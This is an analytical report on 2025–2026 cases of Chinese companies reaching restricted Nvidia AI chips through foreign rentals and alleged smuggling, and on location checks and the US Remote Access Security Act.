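Tom's Hardware added another motive for carrying the data on drives, which was that a transfer over the network might attract attention. In the Journal's account, the team was worried about attracting the attention of Malaysian customs. It had packed all its drives in one piece of luggage in 2024, and in 2025 it spread them over four suitcases to avoid suspicion.

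The engineers brought back several hundred gigabytes of data, including the model's parameters, which they could have sent over a network instead. Even at 100 megabits a second, 500 gigabytes takes only 11 hours to send. A government trying to stop such a project at the border would therefore have to intercept the data on its way out of China. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights would not have helped, because 2,400 H100s would have needed more than three years to reach its threshold of 10^26 operations.

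### Malaysia's inquiry and its permit rule

On 18 June 2025, six days after the article, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that it was checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. The ministry indicated in the same statement that this was doubtful, since servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and data centers there were "free to make their own commercial decisions", according to an AFP report carried by Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). But it added that circumventing export controls was illegal, and offered to help any government that wanted to monitor trade in goods under its own controls. In Beijing, a foreign ministry spokesman replied that China required its companies to follow local law and opposed any attempt to coerce other countries into restricting their cooperation with China.

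On 14 July, MITI announced in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) that anyone sending these chips out of Malaysia, or moving them through the country, now needed a permit. The requirement was imposed under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" provision for goods not on the official control list. An exporter must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will misuse the goods.

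The rule's scope is less clear than the announcement suggests. The ministry wrote that *all* exports of these chips were subject to a permit, but section 12, the catch-all provision it relied on, requires knowledge or suspicion. *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, explains that the catch-all is meant for goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) also says the directive is concerned with such weapons. An exporter of ordinary AI servers could argue that it had no such suspicion. The ministry presumably chose section 12 because that section could be used immediately, without first adding the chips to the control list.

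Whatever its exact scope, the permit rule applies when a chip crosses the Malaysian border, not when someone rents or uses one inside the country. The company that brought drives into Malaysia in suitcases could have continued to do so and to take a trained model out, because the servers stayed in the country.

This makes the hard-drive story an unlikely explanation for the rule, even though the story appeared only a month earlier. The rule addresses diversion, which Malaysia had other reasons to worry about. Earlier in the year, Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers that went from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia. The Singaporean government did not know the servers' final destination. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025), the permit rule came after reports that Washington planned to restrict chip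 shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. A government that expects restrictions on its chip imports has good reason to show that it can police its exports, and much less reason to drive away its data centers' customers.

### INF Tech and 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta

The Wall Street Journal reported on the subject again on 12 November 2025, this time naming those involved. *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* (2025), a notice from the law firm Mayer Brown about the article, which quotes Kendler, gives the article's title and date. The Chinese company is INF Tech, which develops AI for finance and health. Its founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born American citizen who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai.

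INF got access to the chips through three other companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a Californian server maker, which sold 32 racks of GB200 servers to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, so Indosat bought 2,304 chips for about $43,000 each, including the rest of the rack. Indosat installed the servers in Jakarta in October 2025, and INF signed a contract to use them.

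Sources told the Journal that Aivres had found INF as a customer before Indosat placed its order, which suggests that Indosat bought the racks for INF. A sale directly to INF would have needed a license that BIS would almost certainly have refused. With Indosat as the owner, lawyers whom the Journal consulted considered the arrangement compliant. A year later, BIS announced that a data center's majority user had always counted in deciding whether a sale needed a license, a point that none of the lawyers seems to have raised in 2025. On that reading, the deal would have needed a license if INF used more than half of the Jakarta site's computing power.

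Inspur, a Chinese group that Washington blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. Aivres could keep buying from Nvidia because it is an American company.

PC Gamer also reported that the chips "made their way to China", which can't be right. The same article cites lawyers who found the deal consistent with US controls, and delivering Blackwell chips to China would clearly have violated them. Tom's Hardware places the servers at Indosat's site in Jakarta, and according to Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen*, INF has no physical access to them. PC Gamer probably mistook the customer's nationality for the chips' destination.

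INF told the Journal it did no research with military applications and followed US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said all foreign customers went through the same regulation, "whether it is a U.S. company or a China company". Nvidia said its compliance team evaluated partners before they received products, and attacked the Biden administration's controls. Aivres did not respond. INF and Indosat neither confirmed nor denied the contract in their replies, so the account of the contract and how it came about still rests on the Journal's sources.

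Tom's Hardware thought the Diffusion Rule would have prevented the deal. Kendler claimed only that it would have given the government a chance to scrutinise the customer, and the figures support her. At 36,000 TPP each, the chips come to about 83 million aggregate TPP, three times what a foreign company could have imported in a year without a license under the rule's exception for small buyers. They would have used about a tenth of Indonesia's allocation for 2025 to 2027. BIS would therefore have had an application to examine and might have learned about INF from it, but it could still have approved the sale.

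### Alibaba and ByteDance

Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that offshore training had spread to the largest Chinese developers (reprinted in The Irish Times as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*). Two people with direct knowledge said that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao were then among the world's strongest models. If the report is right, leading Chinese models were trained partly on chips that their developers could not have bought.

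The sources said that training abroad had increased steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, the chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. The restriction can't have started the practice, since the company with the hard drives was already renting in Malaysia in July 2024, but it may well have accelerated it. If so, restricting sales of a weaker chip in China pushed developers to use stronger ones abroad.

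The companies typically leased data centers that non-Chinese firms owned and operated. A Singapore data center operator told the newspaper that the practice was "all legally compliant", and the industry then read the rules as allowing ordinary commercial training. But Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* described BIS's May 2025 policy statement as a quiet and potentially broad expansion of the controls on companies that rent out computing, and listed precautions such as getting a written attestation from the data center.

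The newspaper attributed the gap to Trump's withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule. That is only partly correct, because the rule's training condition covered only very large models whose weights were not published. It would not have covered many of Alibaba's Qwen models, whatever their size, because Alibaba publishes their weights.

Chinese companies were using more domestic chips for inference. Beijing did not allow them to move private data out of the country, so they had to customise models on Chinese clients' own data in China. They used data centers in Southeast Asia to serve customers outside China as well as to train models. A lease in Johor is therefore not in itself evidence of training, and the article does not give separate figures for the two uses.

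DeepSeek was an exception. People familiar with the company told the newspaper that it trained in China on Nvidia chips it had collected before the export bans, with help from Huawei engineers at its headquarters.

The Financial Times report gives less detail than either of the Journal's. It names no data center, operator, chip model or quantity, and no document supports it. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Huawei did not respond to the newspaper, and Nvidia declined to comment. The Financial Times mentioned only "high-end Nvidia products", but Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) said the servers ran on H20 chips. That is unlikely, because Nvidia deliberately weakened the H20 to comply with the rules for China, and a data center in Malaysia could buy better chips without a license.

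### Tencent and Datasection

Much of the evidence for the last of the 2025 reports is public because Datasection, the company renting out the chips, trades on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and has to disclose large orders. Datasection was a small data analysis and marketing business before it turned to renting out GPUs. On 4 July 2025 it announced that it had procured 5,000 B200 chips in 625 servers for a site in Osaka, at the request of a potential client it called one of the world's largest cloud service providers (Datasection, 2025).

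Six days later, Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) disclosed a three-year contract with that client worth $406 million. The contract ran through a Tokyo intermediary, NowNaw Japan, which had capital of only 10 million yen (about $70,000). Datasection withheld the client's name at the client's request. The yearly fee of $135 million comes to about $3.10 per chip for every hour of the year, a reasonable price for a B200. The first servers reached Osaka in August, according to Datasection's *The First Shipment of GPU Servers Equipped with NVIDIA B200s Has Arrived* (2025).

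In October the same client ordered a second cluster, in Sydney, for $800 million over three years. The two companies revised the terms on 19 December. Datasection's *(Change to Disclosure Items) Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025) gives the new price as $891 million, plus a one-off $74 million fee for setting up a cluster "dedicated exclusively to the Customer". The chips would be B300s instead of B200s, and operations were to begin in late March 2026.

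None of these documents mentions Tencent. Barron's reported the connection to Tencent on 19 December, relying on one person who had learned of it through business dealings in Japan, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, told Barron's, "I don't say yes; I don't say no." Within days the Financial Times also named Tencent, citing "people familiar with the matter" in a passage quoted in Zuhair's *China's Tencent Gains Access to the "Banned" NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 AI Chips*.

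The Financial Times put the contracts at more than $1.2 billion and the chips at 15,000. Both numbers can be checked against the company's disclosures. The Osaka contract and the original Sydney contract total $1.206 billion, so the newspaper seems to have used the October terms. Under the terms of 19 December, the total is $1.37 billion. The chips are the 5,000 in Osaka and a first batch of 10,000 B300s for Sydney, which cost $521 million. Two-thirds of the chips were therefore for Australia, where the data center was still under construction, although MEXC's summary of the newspaper's report, *Tencent uses Datasection's Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025), at one point places all 15,000 in Japan.

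Tencent replied that its use of cloud services was "both transparent and legal", without confirming or denying the contract. A year later, after BIS issued the November 2026 rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it would affect training and probably slow the company's next model, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue*. He added that everyone in China would have less advanced computing power, "no matter when you actually started leasing or building capacities outside of China", as quoted in CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. His remarks are strong evidence that Tencent trained on chips abroad. They don't show that the chips were Datasection's, though two newspapers with apparently separate sources make that fairly likely.

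Nvidia told Barron's that US rules allowed clouds outside China to serve such customers "by design". Even the Diffusion Rule would have done little in this case, because Japan and Australia were in its first tier, so Datasection would not have faced the caps that applied to Indosat.

Datasection's finances drew more suspicion than its contracts. A short seller questioned its ties to Tencent and to First Plus, an investor based in Singapore and owned by a Chinese national. Datasection was issuing warrants (rights to buy new shares) to First Plus. If a company based in China became Datasection's ultimate parent, the headquarters rule would apply to all its chip purchases. Ishihara said that First Plus had given up its voting rights and wanted to keep its stake below a third of the shares. The rule might not apply even if First Plus took control, because it depends on where the parent has its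 headquarters and does not mention the owner's nationality. Ishihara also claimed that the Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved the use of the chips. It is unclear what the department would have had to approve, since a Japanese company generally needed no license to receive the chips in Japan.

He wasn't worried about a change in the rules either. He said Datasection could cancel its contracts if Washington tightened the controls, and demand was so high that it would easily find other customers after stopping operations for "let's say, one week". In November 2026 the company cut its revenue forecast for the year to March 2027 by 89 percent, from 162 billion yen to 17 billion, according to the Taiwanese newspaper article *美擴大AI管制 日本新雲端龍頭踩雷 台鏈恐受波及* (聯合新聞網). Replacing lost business has evidently taken longer than a week. The cut doesn't prove who the customer was, because the newspaper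 blamed cancelled orders from a large Chinese customer, while Datasection blamed delays at three data centers and slow progress on other projects.

### Where a location check would have placed the chips

The United States did not require location checks on exported AI chips in 2025. If the reports are accurate, such checks would have found nothing wrong in any of these cases.

| Case | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Time for a run of 10^25 operations | Location a check would give |
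|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company, hard drives | About 2,400, assuming eight H100s per server | 38 million | 4 months | Malaysia |
| INF Tech | 2,304 in GB200 racks | 83 million | 8 weeks | Jakarta |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Not reported | Unknown | Unknown | Southeast Asia |
| Datasection, Osaka | 5,000 B200s | 180 million | 4 weeks | Osaka |
| Datasection, Sydney | 10,000 B300s | 540 million | 13 days | Sydney, once installed |

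The times assume that every chip works at 40 percent of its peak speed at 16-bit precision, which is harder to achieve as a cluster grows. The B300's higher TPP doesn't shorten the times, because it comes from faster 4-bit arithmetic, and at 16 bits the chip is about as fast as the B200. Even so, the times differ greatly. The case that received the most attention, because of the suitcases, probably involved the least computing power, and the Sydney cluster would be more than nine times as fast.

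All four clusters of known or estimated size have at least three times the 12 million aggregate TPP that BIS chose in November 2026 as the threshold for computing supplied to Chinese companies. An access rule with that threshold would have required a license in each case if the supplier had known who the customer was. INF Tech would have been easy to identify because its name was on the contract with Indosat. Identifying the customer would have been harder in Kuala Lumpur, where it had registered a local company partly to avoid such questions, and in Osaka, where the contract was made through NowNaw.

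Location checks could still have helped settle factual disputes. A reading that placed INF's chips in Jakarta would have refuted the claim that they had gone to China, and regular readings from Malaysia would have shown how many of the processors that arrived there in the spring of 2025, worth billions of dollars, had stayed.

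## December 2025: the DeepSeek smuggling allegation

On 10 December 2025 The Information published *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*. Six people with knowledge of the matter told the publication that DeepSeek, the Hangzhou startup known for its R1 model, was developing its next major model on several thousand restricted Blackwell chips inside China. They said that smugglers had sent the chips to data centers in countries allowed to buy them, then taken the servers apart and brought the pieces into China.

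If the allegation is true, someone broke US law, whereas Alibaba's reported leases in Southeast Asia were apparently legal. The DeepSeek chips would also have moved, so a location check could have detected the smuggling.

### Inspected, then dismantled

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* describes shell companies buying Nvidia servers for a data center in Southeast Asia and installing them properly. The manufacturers that build Nvidia's chips into servers then reportedly send contractors to confirm the installation and check that it complies with export rules. The chips left only after passing such an inspection, according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Dealers then took them through customs under false pretenses and reassembled the servers in China, according to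 the retelling in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*.

An inspector at such a site, however careful, would have found the right servers in the right building, because nothing was wrong yet. Only a later visit could have revealed the fraud, and smugglers can prepare for later visits too. In a case that US prosecutors brought in March 2026 over servers from the American company Super Micro, the accused allegedly used hair dryers to move labels from real servers to dummies, which they left for auditors to find.

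The smugglers reportedly preferred eight-chip servers to the 72-chip racks that INF Tech used in Jakarta. If "several thousand" chips means 3,000, a low reading, they would fill 375 of the eight-chip servers. At roughly 140 kilograms each, the servers would weigh about 50 tonnes in total, which a few shipping containers could carry. Tom's Hardware reports that the servers crossed the border in suitcases, but only parts could be carried that way.

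Why DeepSeek would have wanted smuggled chips is less clear, since it could have rented the same ones abroad without breaking any rule the industry recognised. We can only guess at the reasons. One might be Beijing's ban on moving private data abroad, and another might be that a foreign provider can't cut off a developer that owns its servers.

### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no substantiation and received no tips about "phantom datacenters" built to deceive the company and its partners and then moved elsewhere. It added, "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive." Gizmodo made fun of how closely the denial followed the details of the story. Nvidia disputed one method of smuggling but did not address whether DeepSeek had Blackwell chips. Nvidia might not have known, since the fake data centers were allegedly built to deceive it.

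*Nvidia Denies ‘Far-Fetched’ Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China’s DeepSeek* (Alleyne, 2025) reports the denial alongside a recent American prosecution over more than $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. That case left little doubt that chips were being smuggled, but it involved older models. Blackwell servers are bulkier, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, once claimed they were too big to smuggle. But in November 2026 Bloomberg found a 72-chip Blackwell rack, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, listed in loan documents from a Shanghai data center and matched its serial number to a Taiwanese manufacturer's product, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Nobody has linked the rack to DeepSeek, but if it could reach Shanghai, a smaller eight-chip server could too.

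By March 2026, Nvidia had stopped calling smuggling far-fetched, at least in its reply to the Super Micro charges. It told Axios that diversion was "a losing proposition across the board" because Nvidia gave smuggled systems no service or support (*AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*, 2026). Nvidia was now arguing that smuggling was not worthwhile, but the buyers evidently disagreed.

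DeepSeek seems to have made no public reply. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) reported a denial, according to which DeepSeek was training on Nvidia H800 and Huawei chips, but it gave no source and other outlets did not report it. PhoneArena also put the number of smuggled chips at 2,000 to 2,300, which is low for "several thousand" and suspiciously close to the 2,304 chips in the previous month's INF Tech story.

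### DeepSeek's older chips

The allegation and a Financial Times report from two weeks earlier can both be true, though they seemed to conflict. The Financial Times' sources said DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips it had collected before the export bans, but in the version The Irish Times reprinted, they didn't say it had acquired none since. The Information's sources were talking about DeepSeek's next model. In both accounts, DeepSeek trained in China. The chips must be different, because Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, after the rules had already barred chips that powerful from China.

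DeepSeek had older chips. The hedge fund behind it, High-Flyer, bought 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2021, according to *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled NVIDIA Chips*. In April 2025, Moolenaar's House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), citing SemiAnalysis, said DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors and might have got around export controls to obtain them, Claims Journal (2025) reported. DeepSeek could well have bought some of the 60,000 legally, because Nvidia sold the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to China until late 2023, and the much weaker H20 until April 2025.

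How much difference the smuggled chips would have made depends on that mix. Three thousand B200s have about the computing power of 6,800 H100s. DeepSeek's 60,000 older processors would have nearly nine times as much power as the smuggled chips if they were all H800s, but only about a third more if they were all H20s. The real mix was somewhere in between, so the smuggled chips could have been anything from a modest addition to a large one. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, in about two months with 2,048 H800s. Three thousand B200s could do the same work in under three weeks if DeepSeek used them equally well.

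DeepSeek also had reasons to want more chips. In a paper of 2 December 2025, it had announced plans to use more computing power for pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training a language model. Tom's Hardware cited August reports that DeepSeek had failed to train its next model on Huawei chips and had gone back to Nvidia's. According to The Decoder, Blackwell chips also have hardware that speeds up sparse attention. DeepSeek uses this technique to reduce computation by having the model use only part of the preceding text. These motives make the allegation more plausible, but they aren't evidence that DeepSeek bought the chips.

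### The site in Inner Mongolia

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, and that the chips were probably in its data center in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, but said "we're not shipping Blackwells to China". DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond, and Nvidia declined to comment. The Chinese embassy criticised American export controls in general terms without addressing the allegation.

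The official gave a location, which neither The Information's original report nor the retellings of it had done. That suggests a separate source of information, though an official who had read the December press reports might also have been more willing to believe new intelligence that agreed with them. Reuters did not identify the official or any document. The timing also matters because the administration was deciding whether DeepSeek could buy H200s, and the official refused to discuss how the news would affect that decision.

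The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips from the model before releasing it. This made the claim harder to test, since the official's account would fit a model with or without such signs. In November 2026, researchers reported traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026).

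Reuters expected the model within about a week, but DeepSeek didn't release a preview of it, called V4, until 24 April. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reports that DeepSeek advertised "full support" from Huawei chips. This doesn't contradict the official's allegation, because a developer can train a model on one company's chips and adapt it to run on another's. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considered it likely that DeepSeek had trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells. The Council was probably relying on the February story.

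Much of what Congress published about DeepSeek's chips in 2026 relied on older findings. On 28 January, Moolenaar wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that DeepSeek ran on Nvidia chips restricted from export to China (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). He based this on the committee's own report of April 2025, eight months before The Information's story. A further committee report in April 2026 again cited the 2025 investigation when it accused DeepSeek of training on restricted chips. These statements therefore don't confirm the Blackwell allegation, which still rests mainly on The Information's six sources and Reuters' one.

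### What a repeated check would have found

If the smugglers removed the chips after the inspection, as alleged, weekly or daily location checks by the exporter would have shown that the chips had moved.

| Stage of the alleged scheme | Single inspection | Repeated location check |
|---|---|---|
| Servers run at the approved site | Inspector finds them there | Chips answer from there |
| Smugglers dismantle and ship them | Nobody comes back | Chips stop answering |
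| Servers run in China, connected to the internet | Nobody comes back | Chips answer too slowly to be at the approved site, or stop answering |
| Servers run in China, disconnected | Nobody comes back | Chips still don't answer |

The last row is probably the most realistic. Training doesn't need an outside connection, and smugglers of 375 servers would have good reason to keep them offline. The exporter would then know that the chips had stopped responding, but not that they were in China. Chips also stop responding when they break or an operator turns them off, so a few missing responses would mean little. But if thousands of chips at one new data center stopped responding in the same month, faulty hardware would be an unlikely explanation.

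By that time the servers might already be in Inner Mongolia, where BIS can't seize them, but the exporter could at least refuse the shell company's next order and send someone to look at the building. Nvidia was already working on software of this kind, Reuters reported on the same day as The Information's story (*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, in The Standard).

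An access rule would have added almost nothing, since nobody in this story rented out anything.

### Who in Congress asked for location checks

On 20 November 2025, after prosecutors charged a group with smuggling chips through Thailand and Malaysia, Moolenaar called the Chip Security Act "urgently needed" because it would require location verification, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2025). The DeepSeek allegation three weeks later was an even better argument for the bill, but he used it to oppose the sale of H200s to China, which President Trump had approved that week. His 12 December letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), did not mention location checks. It argued that the controls were working, since DeepSeek was "now forced to rely on smuggled Nvidia chips". That claim goes further than the report in The Information,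 whose sources said DeepSeek was using smuggled chips but did not say it had no others.

No one else in Congress seems to have cited the story in support of location checks that month. Companies had fewer competing concerns than lawmakers did. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* used The Information's report to argue for location verification, which GeoComply sells.

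On 24 February 2026, the day after the Reuters story, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, cited it when he opened a congressional hearing on export enforcement. He then promoted the Chip Security Act, which he had introduced in the House. He said Reuters had reported that DeepSeek used "illegally smuggled" chips, according to *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026), published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The official in the Reuters story had declined to explain how DeepSeek got the chips. Huizenga inferred that they were smuggled, which was reasonable because there was no legal way to bring Blackwells into China. At the same hearing, enforcement officials acknowledged that smugglers were getting AI chips out of the country, according to IANS's *Hill hearing chip smuggling is going on* (2026).

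Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton, who sponsored the Senate bill, were more careful in a letter to Lutnick on 20 March, published by Senator Cotton's office (2026). They attributed the claim about DeepSeek to "a U.S. official" and listed it among several cases of suspected diversion. They asked the Commerce Department to start requiring technical safeguards against diversion without waiting for the bill to pass. They wrote in response to the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors had named defendants and described billions of dollars' worth of servers.

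Other Republicans drew a broader conclusion from the same allegation. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Axios in December that smuggled Blackwells were a reason to sell China no American AI chips at all. Location checks would do little to serve that goal, because an H200 that Nvidia sells to Alibaba under license would be in an authorized location.

The Chip Security Act's sponsors introduced it in May 2025, before any of these stories appeared, so the stories can't have inspired it. When the select committee explained the bill's origins in March 2026, it cited its own April 2025 report on DeepSeek, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That report came out early enough that it could have inspired the bill.

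## January 2026: the House votes on remote access

A month after The Information reported that DeepSeek was training on smuggled chips, the House of Representatives passed a bill on renting chips remotely. The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It would let BIS decide when to require a license for remote access, but would not itself ban renting.

### What the bill would let BIS do

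Like H.R. 8152, the 2024 bill, this bill would add remote access to the transactions that BIS can license under the Export Control Reform Act. Its definition of remote access, as printed in the Congressional Record, is much like the earlier one. It covers a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction over a network from another place, but only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that using the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

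Almost every term in this definition is broad. A foreign person can come from any country, so the term covers a Brazilian bank as well as ByteDance, and also a foreign student in Boston who logs in to a server in Virginia. But the definition does not depend on a company's parent, so a Chinese company's American subsidiary would probably count as a US person, although its engineers in Beijing would not. Latham & Watkins reads the phrase about US jurisdiction to mean all items subject to the EAR, which include all goods, software and technology in the United States, American products anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with American technology.

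The access must also be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent". Grammatically, these words describe the foreign user, but it is hard to see how a user could rent a thousand GPUs negligently. They make more sense for a provider that fails to check who its customer is. Under the bill, these words don't lower the standard of proof for criminal liability.

The main limit on BIS's power is the loose requirement that the secretary find a serious risk. The House dropped the 2024 bill's list of risky uses from the new text. The 2026 bill doesn't specify what evidence the secretary needs, or whether one finding could cover a whole class of chips.

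Once the secretary made a finding, BIS could require a license from anyone who provides the access. Violations would carry the act's existing penalties, including up to 20 years in prison for wilful ones. BIS could also bar an offender from using American items remotely or renting them out.

The bill would restrict remote access only after BIS issued regulations setting out which items need a license, for which users, and how it would review applications. If President Trump had signed the bill on the night of the vote, Tencent could have continued training in Osaka the next morning. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) said the measure "would prohibit" unlicensed remote access by foreign entities, but that is true only of the rules BIS might write under it. Before issuing such rules, the Commerce Department would have to inform two congressional committees about the risk, the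 method and the likely economic effects, but it would not need their approval.

### The vote

House leaders brought the bill up under suspension of the rules, a procedure for bills with wide support that allows 40 minutes of debate and requires a two-thirds majority. Members debated for less than 14 minutes, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026).

Democrats voted 202 to 0 in favour and Republicans 167 to 22, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 12, 2026* (2026). Thirty-nine members did not vote. The 22 opponents included Thomas Massie of Kentucky, Chip Roy of Texas and Lauren Boebert of Colorado. None of them spoke in the debate, so the record contains no argument against the bill.

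Of the 22 members who voted no, 20 also opposed the next bill that evening, which extended duty-free treatment for imports from parts of Africa, according to the roll calls in the Congressional Record (2026). These members may have been reluctant to pass bills this way, or to pass trade legislation generally, so the 22 votes can't all be read as support for leaving cloud rentals alone.

### Which reports the supporters cited

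No speaker in the debate cited a press report or named a Chinese company. Lawler, the bill's author, told the House that the Chinese Communist Party could still access American technology through the cloud, but gave no example. Huizenga summed up the argument as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either", and mentioned a November 2025 hearing he had held on export control loopholes.

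Gabe Amo of Rhode Island, who spoke for the Democrats, directed most of his criticism at President Trump for withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule without a replacement and loosening restrictions on chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He credited the rule with steps to keep adversaries from gaining remote access, although the rule would have left most Chinese rentals lawful. Amo also claimed that the bill "demands that the administration act", but it contains no such requirement.

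Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, came closest to describing an actual case. His example of a Chinese firm renting a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data center would fit INF Tech in Jakarta. But it repeats, nearly word for word, a statement about the Senate's companion bill in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office. That statement mentions no press report either. Baumgartner also told the House that the bill applied only to users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That limit is in the Senate version but not in the House bill he was asking colleagues to pass.

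The committee stage offers no more evidence. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51 to 0 in April 2025 (Office of Congressman Mike Lawler, *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House Foreign Affairs Committee Unanimously*, 2025), two months before the Wall Street Journal's story about the suitcases of hard drives. The committee seems to have published no written report, since the legislation tracker Open States lists only a cost estimate among the related documents. Lawler's statement after the House vote again refers only to companies aligned with the CCP (Office of Congressman Mike Lawler, *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House*, 2026).

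The stories about INF Tech, Alibaba and ByteDance came out in November 2025 and the one about Tencent in December, too late to have shaped the bill's wording. Lawler (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, had already proposed the same definition of remote access, word for word, in early September, when he tried to attach the measure to that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The stories could still have influenced the timing of the vote. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill to stop Chinese companies from accessing export-controlled American* connects the vote to the November reports, but the outlet draws that connection itself, and the one lawmaker it quotes, Moolenaar, mentions none of these companies.

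Outside groups cited the reports after the House voted. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), dated 20 February and also signed by people from three other organisations, used Barron's story about Tencent and Datasection as its main evidence that Chinese companies were exploiting the gap "at a massive scale". It also cited the Financial Times' 2023 report on iFlytek. Tencent was the better example, because iFlytek may have rented its chips inside China, where BIS would have little chance of enforcing a license requirement.

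### The case for the bill

The simplest argument, Huizenga's, is that training a model requires using a chip but not possessing it, so a control that covers only possession misses much of what it was meant to prevent. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimated that if China rented the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, as reports suggested, its supply of advanced computing power would grow by about 60 percent in 2026. That implies China would have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from all other sources.

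Supporters also argued that BIS couldn't separate harmless commercial training from military work. The February letter cited a CSET review of thousands of AI contracts from the Chinese military, in which almost three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership. This finding is a good reason to doubt the knowledge test in BIS's May 2025 policy, but it doesn't show that any particular rented cluster served the military.

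The legal argument may be the strongest. Given BIS's old position on cloud computing, a license requirement for rentals would be open to challenge unless Congress authorised it. The Senate sponsors, Dave McCormick and the Oregon Democrat Ron Wyden, both relied on this legal gap in their statements.

Some supporters promised more than the bill delivers. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from a hawkish advocacy group, concluded that the bill would mean foreign adversaries "can no longer reach" controlled technology. The endorsement also says that closing the gap would require a ban on such access, identity checks by cloud providers, and clear authority to enforce the rules, but the bill supplies only the authority. Americans for Responsible Innovation more accurately assured senators that the bill would impose no new controls, although its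 purpose was to let BIS impose them.

### Objections and replies

Cloud companies have organised their compliance work around that position. Wise, a trade lawyer at Crowell & Moring, warned that the bill could significantly disrupt that work because providers would need to verify customers and document individual transactions. Latham & Watkins advised companies to plan for losing access to the cloud while a license application was pending. The burden would depend on BIS's regulations. If the rule covered only large Chinese orders, most customers would not need licenses, but providers would still have to check their customers to learn which of them are Chinese. Such checks can also fail. Cloud companies had warned that fake identities could defeat the checks in the 2024 identity rule, according to The Record, and the developer that registered a company in Kuala Lumpur didn't need a fake identity.

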